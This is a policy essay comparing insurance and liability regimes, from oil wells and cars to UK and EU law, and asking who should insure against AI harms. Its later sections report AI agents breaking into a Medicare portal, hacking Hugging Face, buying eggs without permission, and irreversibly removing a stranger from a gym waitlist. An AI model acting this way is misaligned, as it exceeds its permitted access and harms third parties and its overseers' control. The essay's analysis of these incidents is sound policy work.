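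Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines don't, because small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt. They found fewer leaks in seven other states after owners had to buy private insurance, according to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. Their data were statewide totals, though, so they could not see which owners had changed their behavior.

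Tank owners in Michigan had cover both before and after 1995, so the study measures the effect of pricing cover by risk and provides little evidence about the effect of making cover compulsory. Its findings count against flat charges like the tax that finances the US oil spill fund.

The state funds were supposed to require owners to follow the federal technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not always withhold payment from owners who broke them. Paying anyway helped victims, because refusing would have left the pollution in the ground, where it could reach the neighbors' water. But it also gave owners less reason to follow the rules.

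### Oil wells: bonds that drove out weak firms

About 5,300 companies produced oil or gas in Texas in 2001, and 80% of them had revenues below about $1.4m. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. If the owner has gone out of business, the state has to pay to plug it.

Texas deals with this by requiring surety bonds. A surety bond is an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if an operator leaves environmental damage behind. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the operator. Before 2001, operators with a good record could pay $100 a year instead of buying a bond, and most did. A law passed that year ended this option.

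Under the new rule, a $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells. Insurers typically charged between 1% and 2.5% of a bond's value each year, but the rate could exceed 15% for a company with weak finances or a poor safety record. The bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

Each company had to comply at its next annual license renewal. Renewal dates depended on when the company had first registered, so they were close to random. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that renewed just before the rule began with those that renewed just after. For output, Boomhower compared companies that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them.

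The requirement immediately pushed about 6% of companies out of the industry, on top of the 9% or so that leave in a normal year. The extra departures were about 12% among the smallest 40% of companies and zero among the largest 20%. Companies that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Among the smallest 80% of companies, those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4% on average.

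Suppose a small operator's wells bring in $30,000 a year and cost $28,000 to run. The operator can afford a $500 bond, but a $3,750 bond would turn its profit into a loss. It may then sell the wells or shut them down without becoming more careful. In the earlier example, by contrast, the firm stayed in business and bought the $200m safety measure.

Departures like these can be useful. If an insurer can't observe precautions at all, then in Boomhower's model the whole benefit of a bond requirement comes from companies leaving. The premium works like a tax and drives out some companies that were profitable only because someone else would pay for their accidents. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), the published version of the research, found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

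But an insurer may also turn away a careful company because it is new or has little money. Boomhower doubts that this caused most of the departures in Texas, where many insurers and banks were competing to sell bonds. The problem would be more serious in AI, where few insurers offer much cover and a mandate could leave the market to a handful of rich developers.

Pollution also fell. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that companies leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 unplugged wells per lease (a piece of land that a company has the right to drill) before the requirement and about 0.025 afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by a little over 20%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69%.

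These estimates are less reliable than the one for departures, because they mostly compare the years before the law with the years after. Oil prices rose after 2002, for example, which gave owners a reason to keep or sell old wells instead of abandoning them. Comparing Texas with Louisiana helps to rule out oil prices as the cause, since producers in both states faced similar prices. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51%, and the share of departing companies that abandoned wells fell by 4.6 percentage points. But Louisiana's industry is much smaller, and its data are less detailed.

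In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 19% across all companies and by 16% among those that stayed, so the improvement did not come only from bad operators leaving. Companies may have taken more care in order to get a cheaper bond, but the 16% is also a before-and-after comparison and could partly reflect other changes in Texas.

### Bonds that are too small

Texas still has a serious problem with abandoned wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that the state had over 12,000 wells without a solvent owner in April 2026, up 37% in a year.

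One reason is that the bonds are small. Under the 2001 rule, a company with 99 wells could cover all of them with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 per well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that in 2015 bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Ho) found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to pay for plugging an average abandoned well.

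Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue are especially likely to change hands and to go to companies with lower revenue. Transferred wells are also less likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may make business sense, since a small company may be able to run an old well more cheaply. But a sale can also leave the clean-up with a buyer that cannot pay for it, much as shipowners can limit their losses by putting each ship in a separate company. A law that made the current owner of an AI model liable would need to prevent similar sales.

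Utah has begun to address both problems. It now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells and limits the use of a single bond to cover many risky wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

### Cars: more insurance, more deaths

Between 1970 and 1998, many American states made car insurance compulsory, and many adopted no-fault laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the driver who caused the crash. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) studies how these changes affected traffic deaths, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

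Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers had insurance. No-fault laws also increased deaths, by about 6% according to their 2003 working paper. NBER's summary of the same research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%. The summary suggests that drivers with less to fear from a lawsuit may speed, drink before driving, skip the seat belt, or drive more.

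The main weakness is that states chose when to pass these laws. A state might have acted because its roads were becoming more dangerous, or changed other traffic rules at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of insurance from such influences, but the near-random license dates in Texas do this more convincingly.

A later study, *On the Road Again*, covers 1982 to 2006 and found that states had higher traffic death rates after raising the minimum insurance drivers must carry. Most states had not changed their minimums in dollar terms since 1967, so the result depends on the relatively few that did, and those states may have differed in other ways.

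Both studies measure deaths, not whether victims got paid, so neither shows that compulsory car insurance is a mistake. Someone hit by a driver with no savings is much better off if the driver has insurance. Like the state funds for fuel tanks, car insurance may well be better at paying for harm than at preventing it.

### Why the results differ

The results for cars and fuel tanks are compatible because the studies compared different things. Cohen and Dehejia compared more insurance with less. In Michigan, a risk-based premium replaced a public fund that had already removed most of the owners' reason to worry about leaks. A developer with no insurance and $131bn of its own money at stake is more like an uninsured driver with savings. Cover whose terms didn't depend on how careful the developer was could make it less careful.

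The fuel tank insurers also found risk unusually easy to price. One major insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It could base those prices on a tank's age and construction, which are easy to check and closely related to the chance of a leak. Car insurers without tracking devices, by contrast, can't see whether a customer speeds or drives after drinking. They can raise the premium after a crash, but by then someone may have died.

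Tank insurers could also soon find out whether their prices were badly wrong, because Michigan had well over 1,000 leaks a year before the switch. The $1m minimum cover was eight times the average clean-up cost of about $125,000, so the insurer stood to pay for most of the damage from a typical leak. The Texas bonds were much too small to cover most of the damage, which limited how much an insurer could lose and therefore how much it had reason to charge a risky operator.

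Some AI losses, such as frequent small payment errors by software agents whose settings an insurer can check, may come to resemble leaks from fuel tanks. But none of these studies tests compulsory cover for rare accidents that could bankrupt a developer. An insurer could price fuel leaks from thousands of past claims, but a long record of small payment errors would be little help in estimating the chance of a $100bn accident.

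## British and European law: the car insurer, the AI operator and the producer

In Britain, car insurance is compulsory, and the insurer pays first when a self-driving car hurts someone. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems liable for harm and requiring them to carry insurance. The European Union never adopted that plan. Its new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, make producers of defective AI systems strictly liable but don't require anyone to be insured.

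### Britain: the car's insurer pays first

When a car drives itself, there may be no careless driver to blame, and the victim might have to sue the manufacturer over its software. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, British motor insurance law has aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly. The Act therefore makes the insurer itself liable. This part of the Act took effect in Great Britain on April 21, 2021, according to the legal scholar Goudkamp.

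Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a person injured by a car that the government has listed as automated can claim from the car's insurer. They have to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If a cyclist suffers injuries worth £400,000 and a court finds them 25% to blame because they had no lights, the insurer owes £300,000. The Act caps the insurer's liability for property damage but not for injuries.

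The insurer has to pay the cyclist even if the car's owner broke the terms of the policy. Once a judgment, arbitration or settlement fixes the amount, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The final cost depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the crash | Who pays the cyclist | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A software defect that the insurer can prove | The insurer | The car maker |
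| A software error that the insurer can't prove was a defect | The insurer | The insurer, and car owners through their premiums |
| The owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update | The insurer | The owner, as far as the policy provides |

To recover from the car maker, the insurer has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove. The Act therefore leaves the lawsuit over the software as hard as before, but moves it from the cyclist to the insurer, which has lawyers and may have already paid for other crashes involving the same model.

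The cyclist can still sue the car maker, so this is not legal channeling. It also differs from economic channeling, because the car's insurance doesn't cover the maker's liability. The maker keeps a financial reason to write safe software, but only if insurers pursue claims against it. An insurer might find it cheaper to raise everyone's premiums than to pursue the maker over a few crashes.

The design would be hard to copy for most AI systems. Every car on the road should already have an insurer, and its number plate helps victims find that insurer. An AI agent that breaks into a bank account has no equivalent of either. The Act also covers only death, injury and property damage, so someone who loses only money gets nothing.

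### The company that answers for how the car drives

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a second named party by requiring each authorized vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while its self-driving features are on. Victims still claim from the insurer under the 2018 Act. But if the company breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" as a result, the government can issue a redress notice against it.

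Britain has therefore separated two jobs that tanker and nuclear law give to one party. The self-driving entity is responsible for safety, and the insurer makes sure victims get paid.

Much of the 2024 Act is not yet operating. The government was taking evidence on how to apply several sections until March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis, came into force on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In September 2026, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* described full implementation as still to come. Wikipedia's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the government's target as late 2027, delayed from 2026. There is little claims experience to show how well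 the insurer-first rule works.

### The European Parliament's plan for operators

In its 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a regulation and included a full draft. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft would have made two kinds of "operator" liable. A **frontend operator** has some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A **backend operator** continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control over the risk.

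In the bookkeeping example, the shop would be the frontend operator. The deployer that sold the assistant would probably be a backend operator, and the developer might be one too. But the draft excluded any backend operator that already counted as a producer under product liability law. A developer in that position would have been liable only for defects, while the shop could have been strictly liable.

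The draft would have made operators strictly liable for "high-risk" AI systems, on a list that the Commission would review at least every six months. An operator could avoid liability only by showing force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. The draft ruled out the defense that the AI had acted autonomously.

The caps were low:

- €2m for death or injury
- €1m for property damage, or for "significant immaterial harm" that causes a verifiable economic loss

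These limits capped the total compensation for everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If one operation of a listed system caused 100 people to lose €100,000 each, they could have recovered only €1m of their €10m loss, or €10,000 each. The draft encouraged governments to set up temporary funds for such cases, although the resolution opposed an EU-level scheme that used public money.

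Both kinds of operator would have needed insurance up to the caps. That much cover should be easy to buy, but the premiums would be too low to encourage expensive precautions. Parliament worried more that high premiums would hold back research.

If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable. An operator that had paid in full could have recovered from the others according to how much control each had over the risk. For example, if a shop operating the system had paid €1m and a backend operator had 80% of the control, the shop could have recovered €800,000 from the backend operator. If one operator couldn't pay its share, the others would have had to make up the difference.

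The draft presumed that the operator of an unlisted system was at fault. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every update. A general bookkeeping assistant might well have been unlisted, so a careful shop would have had a good chance of owing nothing. But if a hacker had tampered with the assistant and was untraceable or had no money, the shop would have had to pay.

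### A fault-based directive that never became law

The Commission took a more modest approach in September 2022, when it proposed the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have kept each country's fault-based rules but made fault and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

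On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice appeared on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to De Luca's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary.

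Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). Axel Voss, who was steering it through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to Wiggin.

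Victims may have lost less from the directive's withdrawal than Voss suggests. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that passing the directive unchanged would have been even worse than withdrawing it. Claimants would have had to prove a lot before they could benefit from the presumptions, and a weak directive would have made it harder to pass a better one. But Bertolini also expects the withdrawal to fragment the law, because each country will now develop its own rules.

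### The producer under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that already made producers strictly liable for defective products. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*), and it covers products that reach the market after that date (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). An AI model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it substantially.

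American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive counts it as one, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and counts companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count "information" as a product, however, so a company may still argue that a chatbot's harmful answer falls outside the directive.

If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is also liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's. In the bookkeeping example, the deployer would be the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer's model would probably be a component. If the deployer went bankrupt, someone with a valid claim could still collect the full amount from the developer if the model itself was defective. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized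 representative in the EU is also liable.

The directive's preamble uses "channelling" to describe making distributors liable only as a last resort, but this is much looser than channeling in tanker or nuclear law. Several companies can be liable for the same harm, and one company's liability does not give the others immunity.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, is liable as a manufacturer, even if it was the original manufacturer's customer. It can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it didn't change. Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing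 one.

"Control" includes modifications that the manufacturer authorizes. A developer that offers fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's data, might therefore remain liable for the fine-tuned model. A business that downloads a model and retrains it without the developer's involvement is more likely to become the manufacturer. Courts will have to decide the cases in between, such as retraining under a license that allows any modification.

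Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and the victim can't also claim from the software's author.

Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

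Developers also have fewer ways to avoid liability. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as exploiting a security flaw, doesn't reduce the company's liability. This rule is nearly the opposite of the White House's proposal to shield developers when others misuse their models.

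A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defense could matter a great deal for frontier AI, since a developer could argue that no known test would have revealed a model's dangerous ability. The argument gets weaker the longer the developer keeps control of the model, because testing methods improve. Countries may remove the defense for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

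The directive has large gaps for strangers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Financial losses alone don't count. The victim of the bookkeeping assistant's bank theft would therefore probably get nothing under the directive, and neither would the owner of the factory that suffered $50m of damage in the earlier example. Both would have to rely on other national laws.

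The directive sets no liability cap, and neither a contract nor a national law can limit what a company owes the victim. But the directive doesn't require insurance, so a producer with few assets may still be unable to pay. Countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases, "preferably not funded by public revenue". In its first review, due by December 2030, the Commission must examine whether product liability insurance is available.

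### Bertolini's single operator

Bertolini thinks the new directive will rarely help in everyday AI accidents, because victims still have to argue about defects. The study proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator as the victim's "one-stop shop". The operator would be the party that controls the system and benefits economically from its use. In practice, this would be the last party in contact with the victim while using the system to provide a product or service. The operator could then sue others in the supply chain.

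The study criticizes the Parliament's 2020 draft for allowing several operators. Its example is a man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or someone may have maintained the arm badly. If nobody knows which of these happened, joint and several liability doesn't help, because it applies only to parties already found liable. The law could make every operator liable just for being one, but then each would buy insurance for the same accident.

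Bertolini then weakens the proposal by suggesting that the law should preferably hold both the "provider" and the "deployer" liable, to fit the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a deployer is any business that uses an AI system, so the shop would be one. Bertolini argues that this would cause no confusion, because a victim could tell which of the two they were dealing with. A customer might be able to, but the stranger whose bank account the assistant emptied wasn't dealing with either.

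Under the single-operator version, the obvious defendant in that case is the shop, which may have only $200,000. Bertolini expects operators to buy insurance, pass the cost on to their customers and recover from suppliers. An operator that had paid for the same malfunction many times could combine its claims against the supplier. A small shop might have only one claim, but its insurer might be able to combine claims from several shops, as in the British system.

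The study also rejects caps, arguing that €2m may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car accident with several victims. This is a good objection to a single cap for all AI, but a weaker one to caps that vary with the type of system, as the tanker convention's cap varies with the size of the ship.

Bertolini doubts that liability does much to prevent accidents, and gives more credit to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations. Bertolini therefore judges liability rules mainly by whether they compensate victims predictably and at low cost. Evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks suggests that this view of prevention is too pessimistic, at least where insurers can see the risk and charge for it.

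Bertolini acknowledges that another legal scholar, Gerhard Wagner, doesn't accept that strict liability would be simpler. It would also shift some of the uncertainty to the question of which systems count as high-risk. Bertolini finds the AI Act's definition hard to apply and wants an official body to certify each system's status in advance, so that judges don't have to decide it after an accident.

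## Developer, deployer or operator: choosing the insured party

Bertolini would have victims claim from the business that runs an AI system. Trout argued in 2024 that the developer should be the only defendant, at least for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Both proposals give victims a single defendant, so the choice between them depends on other tests:

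- who can reduce the risk most cheaply
- whom a victim can identify
- who can pay, or buy enough insurance to pay
- how many parties regulators and insurers would have to supervise
- whose courts can reach the party and its assets

One party rarely passes them all, which is partly why the tanker treaties made both shipowners and oil companies pay.

### Is a shipowner more like the developer or the operator?

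The operator of an AI system seems similar to a shipowner, who hires the crew and sends the ship to sea. The developer would then resemble a shipyard or a reactor designer. Even if this analogy is right, the precedents support different treatment of the developer, because the tanker convention lets victims sue the shipyard while most nuclear law protects the designer.

Comparing the developer to a shipyard works badly when the developer hosts the model, because it can monitor the model's use, replace it overnight or cut a customer off. A shipyard can do none of this after it delivers a ship. The developer is much more like a shipyard if a shop downloads the model and runs it on its own machines.

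Comparing AI agents to employees also leaves the question open. Trout cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who argued in 2019 that someone should be liable for an AI system's acts as an employer is for an employee's. The shop gives the agent its orders, but the developer trained it and can withdraw it from every customer at once, so either could be the employer. Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share.

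Shipowners were a good choice of insured party mainly because they were easy to find, inspect and insure. The same criteria can help in choosing between an AI system's developer, deployer and operator.

### The case for the developer

Trout relies partly on work by Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, who found that developers tend to be the party that can avoid harm at the lowest cost. Operators can also help avoid harm, but they can do less as models become more autonomous or as the gap widens between what developers and operators know about the models.

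Suppose ten deployers sell bookkeeping assistants to 200,000 shops. All the assistants run on one model, and together they do $100m of harm to strangers each year. These are the precautions available:

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Retrain the model | $10m | $50m |
| The ten deployers | Limit which websites the assistants can reach | $15m | $40m |
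| The 200,000 shops | Check every action by hand | $200m | At most $100m |

The developer and the deployers should both act, because even after retraining, the limits would cost $15m and prevent $20m of harm, which is 40% of what remains.

A liable developer has reason to retrain the model and to write the limits into its contracts with the ten deployers, even if it had to pay them the $15m. If the deployers were liable instead, they would set the limits but might not get the retrained model. Retraining costs $10m and would save each deployer at most $5m, so none would pay for it alone and each would prefer that the others did. Liable shops would do nothing, because checking costs each of them $1,000 a year and the harm it could prevent averages $500.

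Developers are also easy to supervise, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. But an insurer can spread the risk across only those few customers.

Another argument is that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident, but an insurance premium makes it pay according to the insurer's estimate of the risk.

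The strongest objection to making the developer the insured party is that it does not know what its customers are doing. The same model might write poems for one deployer and move money for another. If the developer always pays for harms, the deployer moving money has less reason to be careful. The developer could charge riskier customers more, as an insurer does, but only if it can tell which ones they are.

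The richest developers would also struggle to buy enough insurance. Trout would cap a developer's liability well above what the company could pay by itself and require insurance up to the cap. For a company with Anthropic's $131bn, the cap would be more than six times $20bn, the figure Trout later gave for the most liability cover any company has assembled. The richest developers would therefore have to cover much of a catastrophe themselves.

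### The case for the deployer

The deployer chooses what the product is for, which tools it can use and who may buy it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a Chevrolet dealership whose ChatGPT-based chatbot agreed to sell a customer a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealership had barely adapted the chatbot to selling cars. The dealership could easily have stopped it from agreeing to prices, whereas OpenAI could hardly be expected to know what a Chevrolet should cost.

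Courts can also find it natural to hold the deployer responsible. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot told customers. The victim in that case was a customer who knew the airline's name, but a stranger harmed by an AI agent may never learn which company sold it.

The main objection to insuring the deployer is that deployers often can't fix the model. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without the user's permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against irreversible actions like this, but it failed. A grocery company offering the same agent to its customers could have added a spending limit but could not have repaired the safeguard. Many deployers are also too small to pay for a large accident.

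### The case for the operator

The operator chooses the task, gives the agent the passwords and is often the only party able to stop it in time. The operator may also be the easiest party to trace, since the agent usually acts through the operator's account or internet connection.

Requiring operators to carry insurance could also make a lot of money available to compensate victims. If one defect caused agents at 10,000 businesses to do $1m of damage each, and every business had $1m of cover, victims could collect the full $10bn without any insurer having to write a huge policy. But insurers might not sell that cover cheaply, because they worry about this kind of simultaneous loss.

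But if one business's agent does $10bn of damage, victims get only $1m under the same rule. Supervising millions of operators would also be far harder than supervising a few developers. Britain enforces compulsory insurance for millions of drivers, but it can identify cars by their number plates, and AI agents have no equivalent.

### One party pays first and recovers from the others

Lawmakers could also make one party pay the victim in full and let it recover from others at fault. Suppose the developer's insurer pays a victim $10m, and a court finds the deployer half responsible because it gave the assistant internet access the assistant didn't need. The insurer can recover $5m if the deployer has the money. The victim doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled, and the deployer still has a reason to be careful.

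The drawback is that deployers need insurance too, and developers could pass the entire loss on to them by contract. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, favor letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never agreed to the terms. Without that exception, deployers might have to accept whatever terms a developer offered.

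One solution is a ceiling like the one in India's 2011 rules. The insurer would have recourse only for fault, and only up to a year's fees, regardless of the contract's terms. If the deployer paid the developer $2m a year, the insurer could recover $2m instead of $5m.

### The Medicare breach: an agent that OpenAI ran itself

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The victim was Services Australia, which runs Medicare and had to investigate the breach and secure the portal.

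*How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". OpenAI was therefore both developer and operator, and would pay under a rule naming either one. Nobody had built the model into a product for others, so a rule naming only deployers would leave the agency without an insured defendant, unless the law defined "deployer" to include any user.

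A law that named the right company could still fail if the duty to insure began only when a model went on sale. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model involved in the breach was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a more serious hypothetical, in which researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages machines around the world. Cover should therefore start during training, before the developer lets a model use tools that could reach outside systems. The duty to insure should also bind the parent company, or a developer could run its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with few assets, as shipowners do with one-ship companies.

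Channeling also can't help a victim who doesn't know about the harm. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after it happened. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company found the breach during a review of past runs that began after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

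Liability could discourage such reviews, because a company that searches its records may find evidence that supports claims against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a similar concern about negligence law, under which a company's own records of a risk may help a plaintiff. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a company that never looks for breaches may still avoid paying for them. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, which would help if the penalty for failing to report exceeded the likely damages. An insurer could also require regular reviews as a condition of cover.

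### The gym booking: an agent acting for its user

An employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) summarizes the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's account. The agent reportedly found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The user was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move them up. It removed the person in first place, which moved the user to third, and could not undo the change.

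| Party the law names | Who would pay | Who would have a reason to prevent a repeat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic, through Claude's training | The claim costs more to handle than the loss is worth |
| Deployer | Perhaps whoever distributes OpenClaw | The distributor, if it has anything to lose | Free software may have no business behind it to insure |
| Operator | The user | The user, who could supervise the agent more closely | Ordinary people would need insurance to use an agent |

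For a loss this small, ordinary law and an apology are probably enough. Trout's rule wouldn't apply because the event was nowhere near catastrophic. But a threshold based on size could make it unclear whom to sue. If the same behavior canceled a million people's bookings at a cost of $50 each, the losses would total $50m, and victims might not know whether it counted as one large event or a million small ones.

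The gym could probably trace the cancellation to the user, but the person who lost their place would have no obvious way to know that Claude was involved. Weil and Arnold expect that attributing harm to a particular AI system will generally be feasible. That is realistic here, because the agent told its user what it had done. A developer rule would work better if operators had to disclose which model they were using.

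A fourth company made the booking system, which apparently didn't check whether someone canceling a reservation had the right to do so. If an AI law copied the nuclear treaties and exempted everyone except the named party, that company would escape liability for an obvious flaw. Immunity should therefore cover at most the companies that supplied the agent.

### A modified model from abroad

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change. Suppose an Ohio company with $10m in assets downloads one from a foreign developer, retrains it to refuse fewer requests and sells it as a purchasing agent. A factory with $2m in assets uses the agent, which breaks into another firm's systems and does $50m of damage. If the victim can't enforce a judgment against the foreign developer, this is the most it could collect:

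| Party the law names | If that party has no insurance | If it has $50m of cover with direct action |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign developer | $0 | $50m |
| The Ohio company | $10m | $50m |
| The factory | $2m | $50m |

The last column is the same for all three parties, but American authorities would struggle to make the foreign developer buy the cover. Tran (2026) makes a similar point in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* about a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

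The Ohio company is the best choice here. It decided to weaken the refusals, could have tested the result and is within reach of the local courts. The factory had no part in the retraining and probably couldn't have judged its effect.

But the dangerous behavior may already have been in the original model. Requiring the victim to prove which company caused it would bring back the dispute that channeling is meant to avoid. A simpler rule would make any business that substantially modifies a model pay the victim in full, then let it seek reimbursement from the original developer. A claim against a foreign developer may be worth little, so the modifier's insurer could charge more to cover products built on a model whose developer it could not sue. It could also charge more if the model had a poor safety record. Foreign developers that wanted American business customers would then have some reason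 to make their models safer.

The original developer also chose to publish the weights, a decision nobody downstream can reverse. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a proposal to require insurance against catastrophic harm from releasing them. Under existing law, though, American courts typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control, so such a rule would probably need legislation.

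Enforcement is another weakness, because a small business can download a model without telling anyone. Cloud companies could check for insurance before hosting a heavily modified frontier model, but that wouldn't catch a business running the model on its own computers. Victims of an uninsured business would need a compensation fund, as the victims of the *Gulfstream* spill did.

### When someone misuses a model deliberately

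Channeling liability to the operator fails almost completely for deliberate misuse, because the operator is often the criminal. Insurers normally refuse to cover a policyholder's own intentional crimes, and few criminals can pay for the damage from a major cyberattack. If the criminal has hijacked someone else's account, the account's owner, who is also a victim, might have to pay.

The case for making the developer pay is strongest when its safeguards would have prevented the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without testing how people might misuse it. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm they could not have built otherwise. The developer's usual defense is that the crime was the legal cause of the harm. That defense is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable, and AI companies have warned of this kind of misuse. But some courts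 have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so the developer's liability could differ from state to state.

A channeling law would have to settle in advance whether the insured party pays for harm that someone else causes deliberately. Nuclear operators generally pay even for sabotage, whereas when a tanker is sabotaged, the international fund pays instead of the owner. Copying the nuclear rule would give AI developers a strong reason to improve safeguards and screen customers. It would also make them pay for some crimes that would have happened anyway, such as a fraud in which the model only corrected the spelling in an email.

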